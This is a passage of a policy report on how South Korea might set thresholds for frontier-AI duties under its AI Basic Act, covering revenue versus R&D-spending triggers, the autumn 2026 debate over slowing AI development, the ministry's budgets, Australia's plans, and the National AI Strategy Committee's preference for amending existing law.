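A test based on revenue alone, without compute, would give very different results. At the exchange rate the International Trade Administration uses, 500 million dollars is about 755 billion won. SK Telecom earns many times that, mostly from mobile phone contracts, and LG's research arm would qualify if the test counted affiliates' revenue, as California's does. The start-ups Upstage and Motif almost certainly would not qualify. Duties would then depend on whether a developer has other large businesses, such as phone service or home appliances, even though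 the models are of similar size.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, suggests using a company's spending on AI research and development as the trigger. This would cover a well-funded new laboratory and would not count phone contracts. The ministry would also need to see foreign companies' accounts, which private laboratories do not publish.

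### The politics of autumn 2026

The review reached its drafting stage just as American laboratories were calling for a slower pace of AI development. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, refused to slow down on 16 September. Bae proposed instead that Korea take responsibility for the speed of its AI development by making its AI safe and trustworthy, an idea 박 translates into the slogan "speed responsibility". Bae also listed distillation among the issues Korea has to think through, but did not connect it to the threshold.

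The National AI Strategy Committee took the same position on 1 October. The committee proposed building up Korea's own frontier models and speeding up verification and control even more, at a seminar on the slowdown debate held by its standing vice chair, Ha Jung-woo, according to the Electronic Times.

The ministry's budget plans do not yet match this. 박 reports that the ministry budgeted 36 won for AI performance and infrastructure for every won on safety and trust in 2024, and that the plan for 2027 raises that to 224. Safety spending would grow by 36 percent, and spending on performance and infrastructure by 116 percent. Some of that gap is unavoidable because chips cost far more than evaluators. Still, the safety budget has to cover testing, red-teaming, work on deepfakes and ethics assessments, and a capability trigger would add a large new task.

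Other governments were going further. In November, Australia announced binding duties that would include incident reports and independent evaluations, with a new regulator for frontier AI. ZDNet Korea reported that the duties would apply to any frontier company that wants to do business there. Australia has not yet decided which models will count as frontier, so it faces the same choice of trigger as the Korean reviewers.

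Korea's framework for AI legislation, which the Strategy Committee adopted on 6 November, points toward modest changes. 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, reports that lawmakers had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. The committee wants ministries to amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones. It also prefers clearer standards for companies to additional duties.

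On that principle, a clarification of whether Article 32 applies to models or systems seems much more likely than a lower threshold. The exception is when misuse of AI creates a real danger to life, safety or fundamental rights that existing law cannot handle, in which case the government would legislate quickly. The committee also set up a task force on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. 김 reports that the task force has until June 2027 to find ten additions to the national AI action plan, some months after the ministry hoped to have its first amendments to the Act under way.
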